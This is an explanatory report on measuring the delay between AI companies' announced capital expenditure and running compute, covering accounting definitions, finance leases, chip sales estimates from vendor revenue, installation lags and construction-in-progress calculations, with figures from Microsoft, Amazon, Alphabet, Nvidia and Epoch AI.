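# Measuring the lag from announced AI capital expenditure to compute online

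## The stages between a spending announcement and running chips

Companies that develop or host artificial intelligence announce spending on data centers months or years before the chips inside them run. An AI data center houses accelerators, the processors built for AI computation (mainly Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips), and the electrical and cooling equipment to run them. Companies record spending on these buildings and chips as capital expenditure, or capex, which covers assets that last more than a year. Outsiders can measure the delay between announcement and operation only indirectly, because companies rarely disclose when they bought, received and switched on particular chips.

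Computing power bought with one year's capex may not come online until a later year, although investors and commentators often count it in the same year. Amazon expects to spend about $200 billion on capex in 2026, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that much of the part going to its cloud business, AWS, will bring in revenue in 2027 and 2028. A forecaster who counted the whole sum as 2026 compute could be a year or more early on a large part of it.

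Counting sold chips as running overstates computing power more when sales are growing fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total compute ever sold grows at the same rate, and chips take L years to go from sale to operation, the share of sold compute that is running is 2.5^(−L). That share is about 80% with a three-month delay and 40% with a one-year delay.

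Forecasts of AI progress depend on the same dates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a fivefold yearly increase in training compute has been one driver of recent advances. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled this link formally in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by the time horizon that the evaluation group METR tracks, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve with the compute that researchers spend on experiments. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, one growth rate must be a fixed multiple of the other. If the growth rate of research compute halves, so does that of the time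 horizon. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, they found that agents would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They assume that compute, not research labor, limits the improvement of algorithms, so their result leaves out any runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software without more compute.

The model assumes that new compute takes effect immediately, although Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that there must be some delay between obtaining compute and releasing an AI model. In such a model, a constant lag between spending and running chips delays every milestone by the length of the lag but does not change the growth rate. A lag that lengthens as projects get bigger also lowers the growth rate, which matters more for a forecast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues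 that the lag does lengthen. It projects a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, compared with around 2030 under the simple trend.

### The path of one dollar and one chip

The first stage is guidance, a company's public forecast of its capex. It usually comes on a quarterly earnings call and covers the whole company, so it seldom shows which sites or chips the money will buy. Some projects also get their own announcements, which vary widely in substance. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) describes developers who announce projects without financing, grid studies or equipment orders.

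Next, the company places its orders by signing contracts with builders, a utility and a chip vendor. In most cases it records no capex yet. It records the spending when it makes a payment or an accrual (an entry for a cost that it owes but has not yet paid). Capex and cash payments can therefore differ within the same quarter. For the three months to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases (long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases), while its cash payments for property and equipment were $35.8 billion.

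At this point, the spending divides into two parts that follow separate schedules. In Epoch AI's cost model for AI data centers, about 68% goes to servers and network equipment, and 32% to the building, land and utility connections.

On the building track, crews clear the land, put up the shell, install the electrical and cooling equipment, connect the power and test the result. The shell is the most visible part and can be the quickest. In satellite images of the New Jersey campus that the developer DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius, Knuhtsen and colleagues saw the shell go up very fast and the mechanical and electrical work take far longer. The chillers for the first 50 megawatts (MW) came in two batches. Half of that capacity was ready around October 2025, and crews were still installing the cooling for the other half in mid-December, so a site like this has a separate opening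 date for each phase.

The chip track starts when the vendor records revenue from a sale, which may be long before the chip reaches a data center. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), many Nvidia chips pass through companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which assemble or sell the finished servers, and Nvidia may record its revenue when it sells to one of these companies, before any cloud company takes delivery. Google designs its own TPUs but buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so Broadcom records the sale.

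At delivery, the chips reach the data center operator, usually in finished server racks. During installation, technicians move the racks into the hall and connect them to power, cooling and the network. The next stages are first power, tests of the whole cluster, and acceptance, when the operator or the customer renting the cluster agrees that it works. Around this time accountants can treat the chips as placed in service, meaning ready for their intended use, and depreciation begins. The last stage is use in training, which some chips never reach because companies also need accelerators for experiments and for inference (running finished models for users).

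Installation requires both chips and a hall with power and cooling, so the operating date is the later of two dates (site ready, chips delivered) plus the time that installation takes. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on chips that the company could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", empty data center buildings ready for hardware. Buying more chips then would have raised Microsoft's capex without increasing its running compute.

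Cases of chips delaying a site are harder to find. A partial example is the site in Denton, Texas, that Core Scientific was preparing for the cloud company CoreWeave. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Core Scientific had to redesign infrastructure because Nvidia changed the design of its GB200 system, though permits, weather and construction trouble also contributed to the delay. When the chips are ready too, finishing a building early brings in revenue sooner. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin came online six weeks ahead of schedule in April 2026, which let the company recognize revenue earlier. That would have been very unlikely without chips ready to install.

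### Three clocks for the same project

The length of the lag depends on where on this path an analyst starts counting. The conversion lag covers the whole path, starting with the spending announcement. The deployment lag starts when the chip vendor records the sale, and the installation lag starts when the chips are delivered to the data center operator. All three end when the chips have passed acceptance and can take on work.

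The measured lag can vary widely depending on which stages it is measured between. In a hypothetical project, a cloud company includes a new site in its guidance in November 2023, and the chip vendor sells the chips to a server maker two years later. The server maker finishes the racks in early 2026 but keeps them in its warehouse because the utility is late in connecting the site.

| Stage | Invented date | Time to operation | Name of the lag |
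|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1 November 2023 | 3 years | Conversion lag |
| Order for building work and chips | 1 June 2024 | 2 years 5 months | |
| First payment or accrual | 1 September 2024 | 2 years 2 months | |
| Vendor's sale | 1 November 2025 | 1 year | Deployment lag |
| Delivery to the operator | 20 September 2026 | 6 weeks | Installation lag |
| Installation begins | 27 September 2026 | 5 weeks | |
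| First power to the racks | 11 October 2026 | 3 weeks | |
| Acceptance | 1 November 2026 | 0 | Every clock stops |
| First training run | 22 November 2026 | 3 weeks after | |

If the operator had taken delivery on 1 March 2026 and stored the racks itself, the installation lag would have been eight months instead of six weeks. The other lags would have been the same, and the chips would have started running on the same day. A long installation lag is therefore weak evidence of slow installers, since it may only reflect who stored the racks.

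Published figures often start or stop at other events. Amazon counts from when it spends the cash to when it first bills a customer. Microsoft tracks "dock-to-live" time, which is close to the installation lag, but on its April and July 2026 earnings calls it gave only the percentage drop in that time. The lead times in Epoch AI's projection run from the planning of a new AI model to its release, and Epoch AI says both ends are hard to pin down. For a chip factory, the count begins when investors can credibly signal that they will pay, and ends somewhere between the first chips and full production.

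### Units of compute and power

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a count of chips is a poor measure of compute. The usual solution is to express computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format common in AI training. One H100e is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is a data-sheet maximum, and real workloads reach only part of it.

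FLOP/s measures how many arithmetic operations hardware can perform each second, while FLOP counts the total operations performed. A training run's total FLOP is the hardware's peak FLOP/s multiplied by the running time and by utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. In an example from Epoch AI, 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30% utilization perform around 10²⁴ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. If the same chips start two months late, they perform none of those operations in that period, even though total capex and the number of chips sold stay the same.

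Power, the other common measure of a data center, can mean either IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak electric power available to the computing equipment (the accelerators, the rest of the servers, and the network switches between them). Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE) and cannot fall below 1. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

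Companies do not always make clear whether a capacity figure means IT power or facility power. OpenAI put its end-of-2025 capacity at 1.9 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats this as most likely IT power, which implies about 1.7 million H100e. If it was facility power, the total would be just over 1 million. An analyst who assumes the wrong one can mistake a difference in definitions for hardware that has not yet come online.

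### Four kinds of record

Analysts measure the lag using four kinds of record. Company accounts show when money was spent. Epoch AI, for instance, collects purchases of property and equipment from the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Chip sales figures are mostly estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue by the likely price of each chip. Analysts use site evidence, such as satellite images, permits and company statements, to work out when a building got its roof and cooling and how much power it can use. Records of compute in use, such as OpenAI's year-end capacity figures or press reports of what AI developers pay for cloud services, show how much compute a developer had at a given date.

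Each record gives dates for a different stage, so an outsider usually has to take the start of a lag from one record and the end from another. Pairing records this way is informative only where they are independent, and some are not fully independent. Epoch AI bases its count of the chips xAI owns on its own analysis of xAI's data centers, and its count of Amazon's chips partly on its analysis of Amazon's sites. When it uses chip ownership to infer what hardware a site contains, it excludes those parts of the ownership data to avoid circular reasoning.

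## What capital expenditure figures measure, and when

Company accounts provide some of the earliest dates for AI spending, but the dollar figures in news coverage come from several different measures. A forecast, an accounting entry, a payment and a ten-year contract can all refer to the same data center, and each appears a different length of time before the chips start running.

### Forecasts, entries, payments and contracts

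Guidance mostly covers money a company has not yet spent. Amazon published its 2026 plan in February, so it would spend the average dollar of that plan about five months later, around midyear.

A company records capex as it receives equipment, as its builders complete work, or when a finance lease begins. It may pay earlier, as a deposit, or later, when the invoice falls due. For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported $34.9 billion of capex but only $19.4 billion of cash payments. Finance leases made up $11.1 billion of the difference. The other $4.4 billion came mainly from goods Microsoft had received but not yet paid for.

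By the quarter to June 2026, the difference between capex and cash payments had shrunk to about $5 billion, because new finance leases had halved and payments had caught up with deliveries. Between those two quarters, capex rose 17%, cash payments rose 85%, and spending on chips and other short-lived equipment rose a little over 50%, partly because components cost more.

A tenant with a finance lease records the value of the contract as capex all at once when the lease begins, usually when the landlord hands over the building, but pays over many years. A company that puts up its own building records capex throughout construction. Companies therefore tend to record finance lease capex closer to the opening date than construction capex. Operating leases, which accountants treat more like ordinary rent, never count as capex. If a cloud company puts its own chips in a building it rents this way,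 only the chips count as its capex.

Long-term contracts cover spending furthest into the future. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet begun, both from Alphabet's report for September 2026. Some of the $924.4 billion will never become capex, because it also covers electricity and video rights. Spending the full amount on capex would take Alphabet four and a half years at the pace of its latest quarter.

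### How far each measure runs ahead of the compute

Amazon gives the most useful public figure for the delay between payment and billing. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component. He did not break the range down by component, but chips are probably near 6 months, and land and buildings near 24. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on the company's July 2026 earnings call that processors have relatively short lead times, so Microsoft can commit to them late and slow its purchases if demand weakens.

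The start of billing is a reasonable proxy for the start of operation at AWS, since Jassy says that customers take new capacity about as fast as AWS installs it. The 6 to 24 months exclude the time between forecast and payment. Adding the five months from the February plan to the average payment gives 11 to 29 months, or January 2027 to July 2028. That fits Jassy's expectation that much of the 2026 spending will earn revenue in 2027 and 2028.

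| Measure | When the figure appears | Rough lead over running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment | When the company signs | Months to more than five years |
| Guidance | Early in the year, with quarterly revisions | 11 to 29 months in Amazon's case |
| Cash paid | On payment, before or after delivery | 6 to 24 months in Amazon's case |
| Reported capex | As goods arrive and building work proceeds | Similar to cash, but longer where payment follows delivery |
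| Finance lease | When the lease begins | The time needed to fit out the hall and install chips |
| Operating lease | Never part of capex | None |

### The figures for 2026

Three of the largest spenders reported results for July to September 2026 in late October.

| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Latest forecast for 2026 | Forecast before the July 2026 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | About $220 billion | About $200 billion |
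| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195 to $205 billion | $180 to $190 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | About $190 billion |

Amazon spent $128 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. On its October call, it kept its 2026 forecast and said that 2027 spending would be significantly higher (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Most of the money goes to AWS, but the total also includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

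Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63 to $73 billion in the final quarter to meet its forecast. That would be 23% to 42% more than in the quarter before. If Alphabet falls short, an analyst who relied on the forecast will have counted billions of dollars of equipment in the wrong year.

According to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026), Meta said in October that its 2026 capex would reach as much as $145 billion. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the combined cash capex of five companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. One of the five, Oracle, has quarters that end in August and November, so its accounts cover different periods from those of the other four.

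Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow for the quarter. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow, the cash left after capex, of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. The lag is one cause of these deficits, because a growing cloud company pays for each new batch of capacity before it can bill customers for it. But the size of a deficit is a poor measure of the lag, because other items affect cash too. At Alphabet, changes in items such as inventory and unpaid bills also used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter.

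These totals use different definitions of capital expenditure. Microsoft's figure includes finance leases, while Amazon's and Alphabet's figures are cash spending. Adding the totals is good enough to show the scale of the boom, but small differences between companies may come from accounting.

### Chips, buildings and the average lag

Microsoft also divides its capex into short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, and long-lived assets, mainly data center sites. Short-lived assets made up about half of capex in the September 2025 quarter and two-thirds in the June 2026 quarter. Their share reached about 75% in the September 2026 quarter, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report.

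Chips are usually in use sooner after they are paid for than other assets, so a shift in spending toward chips shortens the average lag. If short-lived assets take 6 months and long-lived assets take 24, the two ends of Amazon's range, then moving 10% of total spending from long-lived to short-lived assets shortens the average lag by 1.8 months.

| Quarter ending | Capex | Short-lived | Long-lived | Average lag under this assumption |
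|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion | 15 months |
| June 2026 | $41.0 billion | $27.3 billion | $13.7 billion | 12 months |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | $33.9 billion | $11.3 billion | 10.5 months |

The shorter lag is an average over dollars spent, so individual sites may not open any sooner. Chips bought in 2026 may go into halls that Microsoft paid for in 2024, in which case the shift in spending toward chips means the company is filling older buildings. The shorter lag also depends on those halls being ready. If they are late, spending a larger share on chips only puts more hardware in storage, as in the shortage of warm shells that Nadella described.

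### Changes in capex that leave compute unchanged

The latest rise in the short-lived share is doubtful evidence of a shorter lag, because Microsoft changed its accounting in the same quarter. From July 2026, the start of its fiscal year 2027, the company assumes that its data centers and offices last 25 years instead of 15. Under US accounting rules, a lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the building's remaining life, and many accountants put the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease on a new building covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life. The same contract can therefore change from a finance lease to an operating lease, which removes it from capex and raises the short-lived share.

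The accounting change lowered Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, CFO Dive reports, while its investment plans stayed the same. The change affects only new leases, so the whole $15 billion reduction falls in the second half of the year. If it is split evenly between the two quarters, the September quarter's capex excludes $7.5 billion of leases. Adding them back would raise capex to $52.7 billion and lower the short-lived share from 75% to 64%, about the same as in the previous three quarters. The accounting change alone could therefore explain the whole rise.

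By October, Microsoft had lowered the forecast again, to about $170 billion, and this cut has more to do with the real lag. In July the company had expected to spend more than $50 billion in the September quarter, including the effect of the lease change, but it spent $45.2 billion. Herrera reports that Hood attributed the lower spending partly to delays in capacity that other companies were due to deliver. A change of definition therefore accounted for $15 billion of the $20 billion fall since the spring, and late capacity accounted for at least part of the rest.

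Rising component prices have the opposite effect, since they raise capex without adding capacity. Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, reports that Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 forecast because memory had become more expensive. If memory prices explain the whole increase, Amazon will pay 10% more for the capacity it had already planned. On Microsoft's April 2026 earnings call, Hood said that higher component prices accounted for roughly $25 billion of the $190 billion the company then expected to spend in 2026. Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets in the September 2026 quarter also included higher memory and storage costs, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*.

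All three companies in the first table of figures revised their 2026 forecasts in July 2026. Microsoft's fell because of lease accounting, and Amazon's rose mainly because of memory prices. Alphabet's also rose, which CFO Dive links to faster investment in AI infrastructure. Only Alphabet's revision is a good sign of more compute, though some of the extra money may be going to higher prices. An analyst can correct for the accounting and price changes by counting leases under the old definition and dividing hardware spending by a price index, but companies often leave out the details that both corrections need.

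### Counting each chip once

The companies that train the largest AI models rent much of their compute, and their rental contracts appear in the news alongside the capex of the cloud companies that own the chips. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft compute between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services and has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon.

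Adding such contracts to capex counts the same hardware twice. Microsoft records the chips as capex when it buys them, and Anthropic's rent then pays for those chips, along with electricity, staff and Microsoft's profit. Microsoft also has to buy most of the equipment before it receives that rent, while Anthropic's minimum payments average about $6.8 billion a year over more than six years.

Finance leases can cause the same building to be counted more than once. If a developer builds a data center and leases it to a cloud company, the developer's construction spending and the cloud company's finance lease both count as capex. If an AI company then rents the capacity, adding its commitment to the total counts the building a third time.

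The total value of customer contracts has the same problem, and it also covers products that need few AI chips. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release lists $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come, including revenue from office software. AWS has $578 billion of such contracts and Alphabet has $567.7 billion. The three total more than $1.8 trillion, but customers will pay this money to the cloud companies, so none of it is investment on top of the companies' capex.

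A safer method is to count hardware only in the accounts of the company that owns it, and to use rental contracts to work out who will use it. This method can still miss chips that a company buys to sell, because they count as inventory and become capex only when the buyer records them. Google now sells complete TPU systems, and Rijo found that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but TPU systems are a likely cause. Amazon plans to start selling its Trainium chips outside AWS at the end of 2027, so this method may miss more chips in the future.

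### From dollars to gigawatts

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility work for $12 billion. At that price, $100 billion buys

100 ÷ 38 ≈ 2.6 GW of IT power.

If the chips were similar to those that made up OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, 2.6 GW would support roughly 2.4 million H100 equivalents. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same power.

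A gigawatt of facility power costs less than a gigawatt of IT power, typically $30 billion. At that price, $100 billion buys 3.3 GW of facility power. An analyst who reads that figure as IT power overstates the computing capacity by about a quarter.

The division also assumes that a company buys chips and buildings in the average proportion, which is rarely true of a single quarter. $100 billion would equip 3.8 GW if it all went to servers for existing halls, or build 8.3 GW of empty halls if it all went to construction. When a company publishes the split, as Microsoft does, it is better to convert the two parts separately. Microsoft's $33.9 billion of short-lived spending in the September 2026 quarter would equip at most 1.3 GW at Epoch AI's price, and less in practice, because some of it went to ordinary cloud servers and to replacing old equipment.

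Actual costs also vary with hardware type, negotiated prices, local wages and tax relief. Epoch AI uses one price for every chip type and year because the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time. A sharp rise in memory prices weakens that assumption. At $38 billion per gigawatt, Amazon's extra $20 billion converts to about half a gigawatt of new capacity, but most or all of it covers higher memory prices. Amazon's own chips, by contrast, should lower its costs. Jassy expects Trainium to save the company tens of billions of dollars of capex a year once it is in use at scale.

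Amazon's figures for 2025 allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate. AWS added 3.9 GW of power capacity that year, while the whole company spent $128 billion, or $33 billion per gigawatt. The true cost was probably lower, because the $128 billion also paid for Amazon's retail operations and for sites that had not yet opened. This is still consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, because AWS runs many ordinary servers alongside its AI chips and its 3.9 GW may be facility power.

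At Epoch AI's price, $100 billion will eventually buy 2.6 GW of data center capacity, but this conversion doesn't show when the capacity will come online. The price is the capital needed to fund a data center by the time it operates. The owner may have spent part of that capital two years earlier or may still be repaying it years later, so an analyst has to add the lag separately.

### Construction in progress as a gauge of waiting time

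Company accounts also provide a direct but crude measure of how long assets sit before they enter service. Construction in progress is the balance-sheet account for assets a company has paid for or accrued that are not yet ready for use. Accountants move an asset out of this account when it is placed in service. If spending is steady, the average time in the account is the balance divided by the yearly flow through it. For example, if a company spends $100 billion a year and the account always holds $50 billion, the average dollar stays there for six months.

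Growth complicates the calculation, because more money comes in than goes out. Suppose that spending grows at a continuous yearly rate g and that every dollar waits W years. Then

- balance ÷ yearly spending coming in = (1 − e^(−gW)) / g, which is less than W;
- balance ÷ yearly value of assets going out = (e^(gW) − 1) / g, which is more than W.

Dividing the balance by new spending therefore understates the wait, while dividing it by the value of assets leaving the balance overstates it. Companies seldom publish that outflow, but an analyst can estimate it as the opening balance plus new spending minus the closing balance.

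Alphabet's cash flow statements show how large these errors can be. Its capex was $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then $27.9 billion, $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and $51.4 billion in the next four quarters. The table combines this real spending with hypothetical waits to give the balance that would result at the end of September 2026. It assumes that all capex passes through the account and that every dollar stays there for the same time.

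| Assumed wait | Resulting balance | Estimate from spending coming in | Estimate from assets going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $51.4 billion | 3.0 months | 3.4 months |
| 6 months | $96.3 billion | 5.6 months | 8.1 months |
| 9 months | $132.0 billion | 7.7 months | 14.2 months |
| 12 months | $159.8 billion | 9.3 months | 20.0 months |

The two estimates nearly agree for short waits, but for a wait of a year, one is about a quarter too low and the other is two-thirds too high. Using capex for the whole past year as the flow does not remove the error. When the true wait is six months, this method estimates 7.2 months, because Alphabet was spending much less at the start of that year.

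An analyst can measure the wait better by working backward, subtracting each quarter's capex from the balance in the notes to the accounts, starting with the latest quarter, until nothing is left. The wait is the number of quarters subtracted, including any fraction of a quarter. If Alphabet's balance were $114 billion, for example, it would equal the last two quarters' capex of $96.3 billion plus half the capex of the quarter before them, so the wait would be about seven and a half months.

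Even a perfect calculation gives one figure for buildings and servers together, and buildings account for most of it. Suppose spending is steady, with 68% going to servers that wait 2 months and 32% to buildings that wait 18 months. The average wait is then 7.1 months, and buildings make up about 80% of the balance. If the servers' wait doubled to 4 months, the average would rise only to 8.5 months. A delay of just over four months in the buildings would raise it by the same amount, so the account cannot show which of the two is late.

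## Chips sold, chips delivered and chips switched on

Construction in progress includes both chips and buildings, so it cannot show how long the chips alone have waited. The deployment lag is instead counted from when vendors sell the chips. Most vendors do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so analysts have to estimate sales before they can estimate how many chips are running.

### Estimating chip sales from revenue

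Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is an open database of such estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It is meant to count chips that are ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on. To estimate sales by Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI splits the company's revenue by type of chip and divides each part by a price for that type.

The revenue figures come from Nvidia's quarterly reports, which separate compute from networking. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the next three quarters. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of compute revenue, and software and cloud services for the rest.

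Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, but its executives say enough on earnings calls to allow a fair estimate. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, brought in about 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024. Its successor, Blackwell, began shipping in late 2024. It brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter.

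The prices come from press reports and analysts. For the B200, the first main Blackwell chip, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, with a middle value of about $37,200. The $11 billion therefore represents about

11,000,000,000 ÷ 37,200 ≈ 296,000 chips,

or between 262,000 and 333,000 across the price range.

Splitting the revenue by chip matters because prices differ so much. In spring 2025 Nvidia also sold $4.6 billion of H20s, much weaker Hopper chips made for the Chinese market. At about $11,400 each, that comes to roughly 400,000 chips. The H20 brought in less than half as much money as Blackwell had in the previous quarter, but Nvidia sold about a third more of them.

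Chip prices are uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some chips in complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone, and Nvidia earns the difference only when it sells the whole server. Such servers made up about 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to a 2023 estimate. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for this.

The dates also need adjusting, because Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month later than calendar quarters. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Sales usually grow during a quarter, so this assumption dates some sales slightly too early and slightly overstates any lag measured from the sale.

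### Checking the estimate against Nvidia's own totals

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provided a rare check in late 2025 by giving total shipments outside China through October. His figure for Blackwell was 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the comparable figure is 3 million chips.

| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch AI's estimate | Difference |
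|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% too low |

The two errors partly cancel, but a Blackwell chip, in the form most buyers choose, has the peak performance of about 2.5 H100s. The missing Blackwells come to about 1.2 million H100e and the surplus Hoppers to 0.3 million, so the estimate is too low by roughly 0.9 million H100e. That is about 7% of the 13 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

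The Hopper figures agree less well than they seem to. Huang also said that Hopper had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's revenue split assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, and its chip count is close to Huang's only because it also assumes a higher price, closer to $30,000. Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's figures, so checking its estimate against them is partly circular.

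Blackwell is the more independent test. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too little revenue to Blackwell or used too high a price in its estimate, since some buyers choose cheaper versions of the chip. It did not resolve the difference.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom accelerators made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google.

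TPU prices are harder to establish than Nvidia's because Google is the main buyer and does not publish what it pays. Epoch AI estimates what each chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, so it would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65% margin. Both margins are plausible, and the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower one.

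For Amazon's Trainium chips, Epoch AI relies mainly on Amazon's statement in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were already working. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 2.5 million, based on the size of two data center campuses and guesses about their share of all Trainium2 chips. That estimate was almost 80% too high, which shows how uncertain a count can be without revenue data or a company total.

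Analysts outside Huawei disagree about as widely over its chips, with 2025 estimates for the Ascend 910C, its main new accelerator, ranging from about 300,000 to 653,000.

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures. For most individual estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom.

### From the vendor's sale to a working rack

Nvidia may record revenue as soon as a server maker has the chips. The server maker then mounts them on boards with other processors and memory, builds the boards into servers or whole racks, tests them and ships them. The most common Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs, so there are many parts and connections to test.

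At the data center, technicians install the racks, the densest of which need liquid cooling. They then run test workloads and replace whatever fails. A large cluster also needs tests with all its racks working together, because a faulty cable or switch may cause problems only under full load.

A chip appears in different companies' accounts between its sale and its use. A server maker records the chip as inventory while holding it. A cloud company that has received the chip normally records it as construction in progress until it is ready for use. Nvidia's inventory includes only products and parts that Nvidia has not yet sold, so a low figure there is not evidence that customers have switched on the chips they bought.

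### How long installation takes

CoreWeave has given one of the few public figures for how long installation takes. According to Epoch AI, the company said in May 2025 that it took about three months from hardware delivery to first revenue. By late 2025, it had shortened this to "within weeks".

Both figures start at delivery, so they measure the installation lag and leave out the time the server maker takes. If assembly and transport took one month, the full deployment lag in May 2025 would have been about four months. CoreWeave may also be faster than most companies, because renting out AI chips is its main business and it advertises that it gets new hardware early.

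Microsoft is a much larger company, but it reported percentage reductions rather than a number of days. In April 2026, it said it had reduced the "dock-to-live" time for new GPUs in its biggest regions by nearly 20% since the start of the year. In July, it said the reduction over its whole fiscal year was nearly 50%. That could mean a drop from 90 days to about 45, or from 40 to about 20.

A drop in dock-to-live time may only mean that suppliers stored the racks for longer, but there is some evidence that Microsoft's improvement was real. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on the July call that process improvements had brought new capacity online earlier and helped the Azure cloud business beat expectations. Customers took up the extra capacity quickly.

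Faster installation can noticeably increase running compute. If the total compute ever sold grows 2.5-fold a year, cutting the deployment lag from three months to six weeks raises the share running from 80% to 89%. This is a one-time gain of about 12% in running compute from the same chips.

Technical problems with a new product can lengthen the lag further. In early 2025, many cloud companies had received racks of GB200s, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs. Epoch AI cites reports that heating problems in these racks delayed many deployments for months. It concludes that an unusually low share of sold compute was running in the first half of 2025. It knows of no comparable problems with the next version, the GB300.

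Epoch AI does not estimate how many chips these problems delayed, but its sales figures give a sense of scale. Nvidia's compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025 was about $35 billion, nearly 70% of it from Blackwell. Together with the $11 billion Blackwell earned in the previous quarter, that Blackwell revenue would pay for about 950,000 GPUs, or 2.4 million H100e. If half of them started three months late, the delay would have held back 1.2 million H100e, about 18% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2024.

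### Chips in storage

Satya Nadella's remark about chips he could not plug in is the best-known evidence that some sold chips sit idle. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he made it on the BG2 podcast after the host asked whether he agreed with Huang that there was no chance of a compute surplus in the next two to three years. Nadella replied that Microsoft's biggest problem was power and finishing buildings near it fast enough.

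Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes Nadella more fully. He first described chips sitting in inventory as something that "may" happen, then added, "In fact, that is my problem today." His remark is good evidence that Microsoft had chips in storage in late 2025, but he did not say how many or for how long, so it helps little in estimating the average lag.

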